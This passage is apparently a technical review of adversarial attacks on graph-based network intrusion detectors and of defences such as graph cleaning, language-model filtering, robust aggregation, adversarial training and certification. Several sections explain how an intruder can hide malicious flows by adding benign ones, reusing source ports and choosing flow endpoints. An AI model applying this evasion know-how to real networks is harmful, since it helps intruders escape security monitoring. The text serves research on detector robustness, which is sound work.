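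In the port scan from the first section, A:40000 sends three probes and has the one-layer embedding (0.40, 0). If the attacker also loads a web page from port 40000, and this flow has the same features as the customer's visit, the average at A:40000 rises from (0.02, 0.04) to about (0.12, 0.22). With the same weight matrix, the embedding becomes (0.86, 0.28). This embedding is the left half of each probe's representation, so one added flow changes how the detector represents all three probes. The right halves describe the ports that the probes reached, and they change only if the added flow also goes to one of those ports.

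Nodes with few flows are therefore much easier to disguise, and most compromised nodes in these tests have very few:

| Test set | Malicious flows | Compromised nodes | Malicious flows per compromised node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 20,284 | 13,755 | 1.5 |
| Rbot | 6,877 | 3,404 | 2.0 |
| Virut | 1,797 | 1,739 | 1.0 |
| Menti | 204 | 201 | 1.0 |
| Murlo | 266 | 262 | 1.0 |
| DDoS | 3,682 | 3,546 | 1.0 |
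| DoS | 4,630 | 202 | 22.9 |
| Backdoor | 4,998 | 701 | 7.1 |
| Scanning | 4,856 | 599 | 8.1 |
| Ransomware | 4,944 | 1,285 | 3.8 |
| Password cracking | 4,955 | 4,598 | 1.1 |
| Injection | 4,818 | 4,493 | 1.1 |
| XSS | 4,650 | 3,722 | 1.2 |

### Results with extra benign flows

On CTU-13, E-GraphSAGE missed most of the malicious flows when Venturi and colleagues added just one benign flow per compromised node. LineGraphSAGE missed fewer, but its detection rate fell below 0.5 in most cases when they added more than five per node. On ToN-IoT, E-GraphSAGE again lost much of its detection rate in the first few steps for most attacks, and LineGraphSAGE lost less.

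Venturi and colleagues plot these results without giving exact scores. Galli and colleagues, including all three members of the Venturi team, repeated the attacks on newly trained E-GraphSAGE detectors and report one exact score. Their Menti detector caught every malicious flow in unaltered traffic, but its average detection rate fell to 0.027 when benign flows were added.

This average must leave out the unattacked test, whose detection rate of 1 would bring the average of all six tests to at least 0.167. If it covers the five attacked tests, their detection rates add up to 0.135, so the detector caught at most 13.5% of the malicious flows even when the attack added one benign flow per node. Galli and colleagues describe the number of benign flows as the total added to the test set, but they must mean the number per compromised node, as in the earlier study, because a single flow directly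 changes the averages at only two nodes and could hardly hide nearly all of the 565 malicious flows.

LineGraphSAGE is probably more robust because it keeps a flow's own features separate from its neighbours' features, and added flows change only the neighbours. Venturi and colleagues give a more general explanation, that converting the graph makes it less sensitive to some changes.

E-GraphSAGE's training may make the drop worse. If most of an infected machine's ports carry a single malicious flow, the training data contains few examples of ports with both malicious and benign traffic. The model may therefore not have learned to classify a node with an average of 0.5 as malicious.

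DoS was the exception on ToN-IoT. Adding benign flows did not seem to affect either detector, no matter how many were added. Venturi and colleagues suggest that this is because the DoS test set has only 202 compromised nodes, which limits the attacker's influence. But detection of Menti collapsed even though it has 201 compromised nodes.

A better explanation is that the DoS nodes have more malicious flows to dilute, about 23 each instead of one. This explanation is incomplete, since 20 benign flows would still lower the average at a node with 23 malicious flows from 0.9 to 0.53. The flows may be unevenly distributed, with thousands at a few ports and hardly any at the rest. The victim's side of the embedding may also be enough to recognise the attack. In the time-window tests, DoS detection hardly depended on how much of the graph the detector had.

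An intruder may still be discovered when the detection rate is low. At a detection rate of 0.027, the Menti detector would flag about 15 of the 565 malicious flows. If those alerts all point to the same machine and false alarms are rare, an analyst might well investigate it. The studies measure detection by flow, but a security team mostly needs to know which machines are infected.

### When more malicious flows restore detection

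Adding malicious flows lowered E-GraphSAGE's detection rate less than adding benign ones, although for most attacks the rate still approached zero when the most flows were added. For Neris, Menti, injection, password cracking and XSS, at least one detector's detection rate fell and then rose again as Venturi and colleagues added more malicious flows. Galli and colleagues often found the same recovery. Both groups conclude that a large number of malicious flows forms a pattern that the detector recognises.

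Sending more attack traffic can hide an attack, possibly because malicious flows differ from each other. For example, a botnet may send spam and contact its control server, which produces two kinds of flow. If a port has one flow of the first kind, adding one of the second gives it an average that resembles neither. With 20 random malicious flows, the average at every port moves towards the average of all the malicious flows, which the detector may recognise more easily. This would explain both the fall in detection and the recovery, but neither study tested it.

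The same reasoning fits the DDoS results. Extra benign flows badly reduced DDoS detection, while extra malicious flows had little effect, especially on E-GraphSAGE. If the flows in a flood are nearly identical, adding another barely changes the average. Venturi and colleagues instead suggest that DDoS attacks already involve many malicious flows from each compromised node, so a few more don't break the pattern, but their DDoS test set has only about one malicious flow per compromised node, and E-GraphSAGE can't count identical flows anyway.

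The detection rate in this test may also count the flows that the attack added. At 20 flows per node, the attack adds 4,020 malicious flows to Menti's original 204. If Venturi and colleagues included the added flows, 95% of the malicious flows scored would be ones the attacker sent as a distraction, and the detection rate could recover while the detector still missed the original attack.

### New nodes

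Adding one new node had no visible effect on E-GraphSAGE. Its detection rate fell clearly only with at least 100 new nodes and five flows to each, and it approached zero for almost all attacks with 1,000 nodes and 20 flows to each. Even these largest additions mostly did not affect LineGraphSAGE, except in detecting Murlo and scanning. Galli and colleagues also found that new nodes affected E-GraphSAGE only when there were more than 100.

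Both studies conclude that adding nodes is less effective than adding flows between existing nodes. But the amounts aren't comparable, because the attacks with existing nodes add a fixed number of flows *per compromised node*, and the new-node attack adds a fixed number in total:

| Attack | Flows added to Neris | Flows added to Menti |
|---|---|---|
| One benign flow per compromised node | 13,755 | 201 |
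| One new node, one flow | 1 | 1 |
| 100 new nodes, five flows each | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 new nodes, 20 flows each | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Adding one new node with one flow can't affect many of the 13,755 compromised nodes in Neris. Even the largest version of the attack adds only about 1.5 flows per compromised node in Neris, compared with about 100 in Menti.

In E-GraphSAGE's first layer, a benign flow changes the average at its source by the same amount whether or not its destination is new. The two attacks may therefore be about equally effective when they add the same number of flows. A fair test would add 13,755 flows to Neris in each attack.

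### How much traffic the attacker needs

Venturi and colleagues conclude that one new communication from each compromised node is usually enough to reduce detection to inadequate levels. Each node is a port, so the attack can add many flows. It adds 13,755 in Neris, or 2.9% of the edges in the test graph, and 201 in Menti, or 2.3%. These percentages may understate the increase in flows. In the datasets that Galli and colleagues prepared, the graph has exactly two edges per flow, probably one for each direction. If the same is true of the earlier graphs, the attack adds 5.8% to the flows in Neris and 4.7% in Menti. With 20 new flows per node, it adds 275,100 flows to Neris.

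Even the smallest version is large relative to the attack traffic. It adds roughly two benign flows for every three malicious ones in Neris, and one for every malicious flow in Menti.

Dilution would take about as many added flows in total if nodes were IP addresses instead of address-port pairs. Suppose a single machine sent all 20,284 malicious flows in Neris, with the values from the earlier example. One benign flow would lower that machine's average by only 0.00004, and the attacker would need 20,284 of them to bring it down to 0.5. With address-port nodes, the attacker spreads a similar number of flows over thousands of ports, so each node needs only a small number.

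Address-port nodes make it much easier to hide one particular connection. An intruder who only wants to hide the transfer of a stolen file needs to add a few benign flows from the port that sends it. If nodes are IP addresses, the intruder has to add enough benign flows to dilute everything the machine has sent.

Either way, the attacker has to reuse the same source ports. Programs normally let the operating system choose a source port for each new connection, and it usually chooses a different one each time. A benign flow from a different port creates a new node and doesn't change the average at the old one, so the attacker's software must request the old port again. TCP allows this if the destination is different, because it identifies a connection by the addresses and ports at both ends. UDP makes it easier, since a program can use one port to send to many destinations.

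Network equipment can still prevent an attacker from choosing the port that appears in a flow record. In many offices, a router replaces internal addresses and ports with its own before traffic leaves for the internet. If the exporter records the traffic after this step, the flow record contains the port the router assigned. Reusing ports can also look suspicious, because an ordinary computer rarely contacts several unrelated servers from one TCP port within a few minutes. Venturi and colleagues wrote the compromised ports directly into the copied flows, so their tests don't cover either problem.

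In these tests, one graph covers the whole test set, so a benign flow can hide a malicious one from hours earlier. On a real network with ten-minute graphs, the attacker would have to send both flows in the same ten-minute window. But shorter windows leave fewer flows at each node, so each added flow dilutes the average more. None of these experiments tested the attacks with different time windows.

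### Choosing where the flows go

Mouzaoui, Han and colleagues, in *Towards Problem Space-constrained Adversarial Attacks*, object that Venturi and colleagues place their flows at random, so many of them may have no effect. They search for the most damaging places instead. Their attacker wants to cause false alarms, not evade detection, and solves

$$\max_{A'}\; L\left(f(A', X, E),\, y\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|A - A'\|_0 \le 2b$$

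Here $A$ is a table of which nodes are connected, and $A'$ is the same table after the attack. $X$ and $E$ are the node and flow features, $f$ is the detector, $y$ is the true labels, and $L$ is the loss. The attacker may add at most $b$ flows, each of which changes two entries in the table.

Checking every combination of flows would take far too long, so they use a greedy search:

1. For every node that the attacker controls and every possible destination, add a flow temporarily, run the detector and record the loss.
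2. Keep the flow that raises the loss most.
3. Repeat until the attacker has added $b$ flows.

They also describe a more realistic version that limits the search to destinations and features that fit the protocol, but they have not finished defining normal traffic.

Their results come from running the search without these limits against E-GraphSAGE, on a graph of 60,010 flows from the BoT-IoT dataset. Adding 50 flows raised the false-positive rate from 2% to 16%, or from about 28 to 220 of the 1,375 benign flows. The detection rate rose from 92% to 93%. Most of the increase in loss came from the first ten flows added. The count of malicious flows also rose by 50, so the added flows were malicious.

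Fifty flows are less than 0.1% of this graph, which suggests that a well-informed attacker needs far fewer flows than a random one. But the two attackers have different goals, and nobody has shown the same reduction for evasion. The well-informed attacker also has the graph and the loss function, and an intruder without them couldn't run the first step of the search. Some of the 50 flows may be impossible in real traffic, because this version of the search doesn't check whether they fit the protocol.

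Mouzaoui and colleagues argue that the greedy search comes close to the best possible attack because the problem is "weakly submodular", meaning roughly that each added flow tends to matter less than the ones before it. On such problems, greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible result, where $\gamma$ measures how strongly this property holds. They give $\gamma$ as at most $1/b$, so with $b = 50$ added flows the guarantee is at most 2% of the best possible result. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for the attack than the theory.

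Their early results suggest that malicious flows to benign hosts with many connections cause the most false alarms. This is surprising, since the average at a busy node should be the hardest to change. But each small change affects many benign flows, some of which may already have been close to the alarm threshold. A few added flows with extreme feature values could also shift a busy node's average.

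Even fewer added flows may be enough to fool detectors that learn which connections between computers are normal and flag unlikely ones. *Are We There Yet?* cites earlier work in which ten added access records fooled one such detector, Euler, on the LANL dataset. Its own tests found VGRNN, Euler and Argus vulnerable to evasion, particularly on LANL. E-GraphSAGE is a different type of detector, so the earlier result doesn't show that ten added flows would hide a botnet from it.

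### GIANT

Choosing a good location is harder when the attacker doesn't know how the detector builds its graph. In *GIANT*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) present an attack for this situation. They criticise earlier studies for assuming an attacker who is either too weak, adding flows at random, or too strong, with privileged access to the network or knowledge of the complete graph. Their attack adds flows without changing existing traffic.

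GIANT first converts the traffic into a line graph, though the target detector may use another kind of graph. The line graph is still a reasonable guide to which flows an added flow would influence, because flows that share an endpoint usually affect each other in other graph detectors too.

The attack then repeats two phases as it adds flows. The first chooses the new flow's endpoints, and the second optimises its features. Zhao and colleagues try to balance the damage to the detector against the risk that someone notices the added traffic.

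An added flow's endpoints determine which existing flows it can affect. In the port-scan example, a flow from A:40000 to V:443 shares an endpoint with all three probes and with the customer's visit. If the attacker sends it from a new port to an unused port on V, it still shares endpoints with those flows in a graph of IP addresses, but not in a graph of address-port pairs. Reusing A:40000 therefore lets the new flow affect the probes in both kinds of graph.

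The new flow's features determine how much it changes its neighbours. The three probes have an average scaled byte count of 0.04. The customer's visit, with a value of 0.77, would raise this average to 0.22 if it came from A:40000, and a large download with a value of 3 would raise it to 0.78. One carefully chosen flow can therefore shift the average as much as many ordinary ones, which the random copies of Venturi and colleagues can do only by luck. But a very large download may also attract attention, so the attacker has to balance its effect against the risk of detection.

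Zhao and colleagues tested GIANT on two public datasets, one from internet-of-things devices and one from a cloud environment. They report that it was effective and efficient compared with existing attacks, and that it transferred to detectors with different designs.

The last result matters most for a real intruder. An intruder who gets no feedback from the detector would have to optimise the added flows on a substitute model, and those flows are useful only if they also fool the real detector.

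### REAL-IoT's new nodes and missing flows

Zhan and colleagues added nodes to the graph without using the detector's parameters. Each node in their graph is an IP address, and the new nodes send flows to existing machines. They compare the attack to a flood with forged source addresses, where every forged address becomes a new node. Venturi and colleagues instead sent flows from compromised machines to new nodes.

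In the table below, the percentage of new nodes appears to be relative to the number of existing ones. The false-positive rate and the malicious share are approximate values calculated from the other scores:

| Detector | New nodes | Precision | Recall | AUC | False-positive rate | Malicious share of test flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-GraphSAGE | None | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 4% | 45% |
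| E-GraphSAGE | 5% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 22% | 60% |
| E-GraphSAGE | 10% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 37% | 66% |
| E-GraphSAGE | 20% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 57% | 73% |
| CAGN-GAT Fusion | None | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 3% | 47% |
| CAGN-GAT Fusion | 5% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 10% | 46% |
| CAGN-GAT Fusion | 20% | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 15% | 44% |

Recall hardly changed for either detector, but precision fell because false alarms increased. Anomal-E's precision likewise fell from 0.91 to 0.40, while its recall stayed at 0.10. A plausible reason is that the new flows change the averages at the machines that receive them, so the detector starts to flag other people's ordinary traffic to those machines. The extra false alarms would help an attacker overwhelm the security team but not stay hidden.

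For E-GraphSAGE, even the stable recall is hard to interpret. The malicious share of the test flows seems to rise from 45% to 73%, which could happen if Zhan and colleagues labeled the added flows malicious and included them in the score. In that case, the number of malicious flows would have more than tripled, and with an overall recall of 0.84, the detector could have caught anywhere from about half to all of the original malicious flows. CAGN-GAT Fusion doesn't have this problem because the malicious share of its test flows stays about the same.

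Zhan and colleagues also found that deleting up to 30% of the edges for Anomal-E and E-GraphSAGE, and up to 20% for CAGN-GAT Fusion, had almost no effect. An intruder can't delete recorded flows, so this result is more relevant to missing data than to attacks.

The result makes sense for a detector that uses averages. If an IP address has 100 flows and a feature has a standard deviation of 0.30 across them, deleting 30 flows at random typically moves the feature's average by only about 0.02. Deleting flows in the same way could do more damage with address-port nodes, because many of them have only one or two flows.

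### Feature attacks and structural attacks compared

Zhan and colleagues conclude that changing features with PGD does more damage than changing the graph. Venturi and colleagues conclude the opposite, that their detectors resist feature attacks but not structural ones. Both can be right about their own experiments, because they gave the two kinds of attack very different advantages:

| | Venturi and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
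|---|---|---|
| Feature attack | Fixed increases, chosen without using the model | PGD, which uses the model's gradients |
| Structural attack | Up to 20 flows for every compromised node | New nodes, up to 20% of the existing number, placed without using the gradients |
| What a node stands for | Address and port | IP address |
| Main evidence | Detection rate | Accuracy and F1 |

In the feature attacks, the attacker had full knowledge of the model in one study and none in the other. In the structural attacks, the attacker had similarly little knowledge in both studies, but Venturi and colleagues targeted every compromised node. Their nodes also had few flows, which made dilution easy. An IP address usually has many more flows.

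Which attack does more damage also depends on the metric. For E-GraphSAGE, the largest PGD attack and the largest node injection both lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.73. PGD lowered F1 more, to 0.76 compared with 0.82 for node injection. But node injection, the structural attack, lowered AUC to 0.78, while PGD left it at about 0.90.

Neither PGD nor node injection lowered E-GraphSAGE's recall, and PGD raised it to 0.91. By the measure Venturi and colleagues used, then, neither attack helped malicious flows evade it. PGD did help malicious flows evade CAGN-GAT Fusion, whose recall fell to 0.54, compared with 0.71 after node injection.

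A direct comparison would test both attacks on the same detector and graph, with the same attacker knowledge. It would also need a shared measure of effort, such as the number of extra packets, because 0.7 standard deviations and 20% more nodes have no common unit. The detection rate should count only the original malicious flows, not added traffic or other people's altered flows.

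## Defences against added flows and hosts

A defender can't stop an intruder from sending extra traffic, but can try to limit its effect on the detector. Galli and colleagues divide the defences into three families: cleaning the graph before classification, changing how the model combines neighbouring flows, and training the model on attacked graphs. Researchers developed most methods in the first two families on citation networks, where nodes are scientific papers and edges are citations. Flow graphs differ enough from these networks that some of the methods would need major changes to work.

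### Cleaning the graph

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, describe three well-known ways to clean a graph:

- Jaccard-GCN deletes every edge between two nodes whose features have too little in common.
- SVD-GCN replaces the table of connections with an approximation that keeps only its strongest patterns.
- ProGNN learns a corrected graph and the model together, and favours graphs with few edges and similar neighbours.

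All three defences rely on added edges looking different from real ones. In citation networks they often do, because attacks tend to link papers on unrelated subjects.

In E-GraphSAGE's flow graph, every node starts with the same vector of ones, so any two endpoints are perfectly similar and Jaccard-GCN would delete no edges. A line graph has flow features on its nodes, which a filter could compare, but the result depends on the similarity measure. GNNGuard, a related defence that filters edges inside the model, uses cosine similarity, which ignores the magnitude of the feature vectors. In the port scan from the first section, the cosine similarity is 0.89 between probes f1 and f3, and 0.96 between f3 and the customer's visit. With these invented numbers, the filter would cut the link between the two probes before the link between f3 and the customer's visit.

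Deleting an edge also does more harm in a flow graph than in a citation network, where it removes some context about a paper. Each edge in a flow graph is a flow that the detector is supposed to classify, so a filter that deletes a malicious flow helps the intruder. The detector could still classify the deleted flow separately, but without its context.

Galli and colleagues add that cleaning often requires prior knowledge of the attack and can remove legitimate flows. Cleaning a large graph can also take a lot of memory. The Neris test graph has 216,225 nodes, so if ProGNN stored a weight for every possible connection, it would need about 47 billion numbers, or 187 gigabytes at four bytes each.

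### Language models as a filter

Zhan and colleagues tried cleaning the graph with large language models. They added nodes to a small graph, then gave a language model a description of each node and asked for a score from 0 (probably normal) to 1 (probably anomalous). They deleted the flagged nodes and their flows, then ran CAGN-GAT Fusion on the rest. One test had 100 original nodes and 20 added nodes, and the other had 1,000 and 200.

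| Language model | F1, 100 nodes | Added nodes flagged | Original nodes flagged | F1, 1,000 nodes | Added nodes flagged | Original nodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean graph | 0.720 | – | – | 0.821 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.770 | 20 | 14 | 0.838 | 197 | 58 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.815 | 20 | 35 | 0.834 | 200 | 69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.655 | 4 | 14 | 0.728 | 35 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.661 | 1 | 2 | 0.673 | 0 | 164 |
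| DeepSeek R1 | 0.608 | 1 | 40 | Not tested | – | – |

GPT-4o and LLaMA 4 detected nearly all the added nodes, and F1 rose. With the other three models, F1 fell below its value on the clean graph.

The rise in F1 doesn't show that filtering repaired the damage from the attack, because the first row is the graph before the attack. A companion poster, *Enhancing GNN Robustness for Network Intrusion Detection via Agent-based Analysis* (Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi, 2025), labels that row "Clean". Neither publication gives the attacked graph's score without filtering, so we can't calculate how much of the loss the filter recovered.

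In the smaller test, GPT-4o removed all 20 added nodes and 14 original ones, which left the clean graph minus 14 machines. The increase from 0.720 to 0.770 must therefore come from leaving those 14 machines and their flows out of the test. On a real network, this removal would have left 14% of the machines unmonitored.

Zhan and colleagues also list an "LLM recall" for each language model, which may be the recall of CAGN-GAT Fusion after filtering. It can't be the share of added nodes that the language model found, because DeepSeek R1 has a value of 0.960 but found one of 20. If the column is the recall of CAGN-GAT Fusion, the malicious share of the flows in the smaller test ranged from about 32% to 55% depending on the language model, and the F1 scores come from quite different sets of flows.

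The task may also have been too easy, because Zhan and colleagues say that the description of each node distinguished its original flows from those connected to "synthetic attack infrastructure". This distinction reveals much of the answer, and no real network would supply it. But the prompt in their appendix doesn't include it, and contains instructions to compare a node's features with its neighbours'. Claude 3.5 Haiku found only one of 220 added nodes across the two tests, which would be surprising if the descriptions had clearly labelled the attack traffic.

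A simple rule might have worked as well. The added nodes are new addresses that send flows to existing machines, so a program could flag any new address that never receives a connection. Zhan and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

Language models are also expensive and slow. GPT-4o cost about $0.05 per call, and DeepSeek R1 took about 60 seconds per prompt. With one call per node, processing the Neris test graph would cost about $10,800 with GPT-4o, or take 150 days with DeepSeek R1 if the calls ran one after another. All five language models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. A newer model might flag fewer benign machines, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test.

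### Mean, trimmed mean and median

The second family changes the model itself. Benign flows can hide a malicious one because E-GraphSAGE averages the flows at each node, so an obvious remedy is to replace the mean with a statistic that is harder to shift. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, tested two. The median is the middle value. The trimmed mean drops a fraction $\alpha$ of the values at each end and averages the rest. For $n$ values sorted from $x_1$ to $x_n$, it is

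$$\frac{1}{n - 2\lfloor \alpha n \rfloor} \sum_{i=\lfloor \alpha n \rfloor + 1}^{n - \lfloor \alpha n \rfloor} x_i$$

where $\lfloor \alpha n \rfloor$ is $\alpha n$ rounded down.

They compare these statistics by their breakdown point, the smallest share of added values that can move the result as far as the attacker likes. With $n$ values in total, the breakdown point is $1/n$ for the mean, because one extreme value is enough. It is $(\lfloor \alpha n \rfloor + 1)/n$ for the trimmed mean and 1/2 for the median.

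The table below applies all three to flows from earlier examples, with $\alpha = 0.25$. In the first six rows, each malicious flow has the value 0.9 and each benign flow 0.1.

| Flows at the node | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 10 malicious, 5 added benign | 0.633 | 0.722 | 0.900 |
| 1 malicious | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 malicious, 1 added benign | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
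| 1 malicious, 2 added benign | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.100 |
| 1 malicious, 5 added benign | 0.233 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 probes (0.06, 0.03, 0.03) | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| The same probes and one large download (3.00) | 0.780 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| A server with 90 benign flows (0.40) and 10 probes (0.04) | 0.364 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The median works well when the attacker adds a few flows to a port that already has many, or adds one extreme flow. It does worse than the mean when the added flows outnumber the original ones. A port with one malicious flow and two benign ones has a median of 0.1, the same as a port with only benign traffic, while the mean still partly reflects the malicious flow. In most of the botnet test sets that Venturi and colleagues used, compromised ports have about one malicious flow each, so adding a single flow is enough to reach the median's breakdown point.

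The last row shows another drawback. At a busy server, the probes are the outliers, so the median discards the evidence of the scan. However, an attacker who wants to cause false alarms at that server would also find its median hard to move. Robust aggregation may therefore be better at preventing false alarms about other people's traffic than at detecting an intruder.

Chen and colleagues found that the median version had clear benefits on citation networks. They first tried every possible single-edge change around each node of the Cora network. Adding one edge could change the prediction for 80% of the nodes, while deleting one could do so for 14%. They then attacked 1,000 nodes with Nettack, an algorithm that chooses which edges to change. On a scale from 0 to 15 that combines accuracy after one to five changes, an ordinary graph convolutional network scored 2.05 and the median version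 scored 4.59. Without an attack, the two were about equally accurate (86.6% and 87.0%).

Their model counts each node as its own neighbour, so even the most isolated paper has at least two original values to set against an added one. This gives it an advantage over E-GraphSAGE, where a port with a single flow has only one original value.

No published test seems to use the median or trimmed mean on a flow graph. Galli and colleagues warn that changes to a model's architecture usually slow it down, which delays alarms. Sorting the values at every node would take more time than averaging them, though how much more on real traffic is unknown.

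A simpler change would be to give the final classifier each flow's own features along with the embeddings of its endpoints, as MalMoE does. Added flows can't alter a flow's own features. LineGraphSAGE also keeps these features separate, and it was more robust to added flows without any special defence. However, a detector that relies more on these features may be easier to fool by changing them.

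### Adversarial training on reassigned flows

Adversarial training adds attacked examples with correct labels to the training data. It doesn't slow down classification, but it takes longer to train, and the developer has to repeat it whenever the detector needs retraining for new traffic. Galli and colleagues applied it to E-GraphSAGE on CTU-13 and ToN-IoT, with a separate detector for each type of attack and ten benign flows per malicious one. They trained each detector in two phases:

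1. In the warm-up phase, the detector trains on the unaltered graph for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Attacked examples could make training unstable at this stage.
2. In the hardening phase, it trains for another 100 epochs on a graph with extra flows. Each extra flow is a copy of a benign flow with the same features, but with both endpoints replaced by nodes that have very few flows.

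The number of extra flows increases every 20 epochs, as the "intensity" rises from 1 to a maximum of 5. The paper doesn't make the unit of intensity clear. The training data for the Menti botnet has 22,600 benign flows, so the maximum would be 1,130 extra flows if the intensity is a percentage of that number, and 113,000 if it is a multiple. Galli and colleagues call the changes "low-intensity", which suggests a percentage.

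The rule for choosing endpoints is also unclear. The chosen nodes are described as having a degree below the first percentile. But Menti's training graph has 24,860 flows and 29,327 nodes, an average of 1.7 flows per node, so at least 30% of the nodes must have only one flow. That is the minimum, so no node can have a lower degree than 99% of the others. The endpoints were probably chosen from all the nodes with a single flow.

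The method may work because it gives the detector examples of ports with mixed traffic, which the original training data mostly lacks. Most of Menti's compromised ports have one malicious flow, so they would be in the pool and would receive some of the extra benign flows.

Hardening barely changed the average F1 on unaltered traffic, from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on ToN-IoT. These gains are too small to mean much, and longer training could explain them, since the paper doesn't report whether the ordinary detectors were also trained for 200 epochs.

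False alarms can rise even when F1 is stable. For the Virut botnet, F1 stayed at 0.945, but recall rose from 0.913 to 0.944 while precision fell from 0.979 to 0.947. The false-positive rate therefore rose from about 0.2% to 0.5%. On a network with 1,000 benign flows per malicious one, that would reduce precision from about 0.32 to 0.15.

Hardening raised the average detection rate for Menti under added benign flows from 0.027 to 0.926. If this average covers only the five attacked tests, as it seems to, the hardened detector caught at least 63% of malicious flows in each test, even with 20 benign flows added per compromised node.

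Detection improved most for Menti. It also improved clearly for Rbot, Murlo, DDoS and password cracking, but Galli and colleagues plot those results without giving exact scores. The hardened detectors were also more robust to added malicious flows and new nodes, which weren't in their training data.

The tests favour the defence because the training examples closely resemble the attacks. Both use copies of benign flows from the same dataset with new endpoints chosen at random. Galli and colleagues note that adversarial training generally works only against predictable attacks similar to the training examples, and can create a false sense of robustness. They didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence and chooses flows to get around it.

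### Attacks designed to beat the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested such attacks on seven defences for general graphs, including Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, ProGNN and GNNGuard. They chose the seven before running any experiments, to represent the main approaches in a list of 49 defences. In most earlier tests, researchers had computed an attack on an undefended model and applied it unchanged to the defended one.

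Researchers designed a separate attack for each defence. If a defence deletes edges between dissimilar nodes, for example, the attacker adds only edges that the defence would keep. Where part of a defence prevented the attacker from computing gradients, they replaced that part with a similar function while searching for an attack, then tested the attack on the original defence. Developing a first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

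The adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended graph convolutional network. Only GRAND and a method based on a softened median kept some of their advantage, and only in some settings.

These results may understate how well GNNGuard, GRAND and the softened median would protect flow graphs. Deleting edges was especially effective against these three defences, but an intruder can only add flows, not delete recorded ones. SVD-GCN is less likely to benefit from this restriction, because the attack on it mainly added connections to nodes that already had many, and any intruder can contact a popular server.

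Newer tests show how much a defence's results depend on the choice of attack. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports over 453,000 experiments on general graphs. When attackers could change one edge per target on Cora, an ordinary graph convolutional network misclassified up to 32% of the targets, and GNNGuard at most 8%. But the attackers didn't know which defence they faced, and the study explicitly excluded attacks designed against a particular defence.

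Attackers also keep finding better search methods. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) starts with random sets of edge changes, keeps the most damaging ones, then combines and mutates them. It needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. In tests, again on general graphs, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack.

Nobody seems to have published an adaptive attack on a defended flow-graph detector. The hardened E-GraphSAGE would be a good first target, because Galli and colleagues tested it only with random flows and released their code. An attacker could train a hardened substitute on public data, search for benign flows that hide malicious ones from it, and then try those flows against the real detector. Mujkanovic and colleagues excluded adversarial training from their tests, so we can't tell from their results whether this would work.

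### Certified robustness

A certificate proves that no attack within a stated limit can change a particular prediction, so the defender does not need to guess the attacker's method. *AGNNCert* (2025) describes how an earlier method, GNNCert, provides certificates by voting. GNNCert uses a hash function to assign each edge to one of many subgraphs, classifies each subgraph separately and takes the majority vote.

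Suppose 45 of 60 subgraphs vote "malicious" and 15 vote "benign". Each added edge falls into only one subgraph, so it can change at most one vote. After 14 added edges, the vote is at worst 31 to 29, so the verdict must still be "malicious".

GNNCert classifies whole graphs, not individual nodes or edges, and its guarantee doesn't cover added nodes. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides a guarantee that does. It certifies many nodes together, because an attacker with a limited number of additions can't attack every node at full strength. On the citation network Citeseer, with added nodes equal to 5% of the graph, this raised the share of certified nodes from 0% to 81.2%.

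No published certificate seems to cover flows added to a flow graph at test time. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a language-model detector against small changes to flow features. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) certifies graph neural networks against changes to the training graph.

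Adapting the voting method would be difficult because it splits up the patterns that a graph detector is supposed to find. To classify a single flow, the developer would have to put that flow into every subgraph and divide the other flows among the subgraphs. With 60 subgraphs, the other two probes in the example scan would have a 1 in 60 chance of landing in the same one, and at least 58 subgraphs would contain neither. Using fewer subgraphs would keep more of the scan together, but the certificate would cover fewer added flows.
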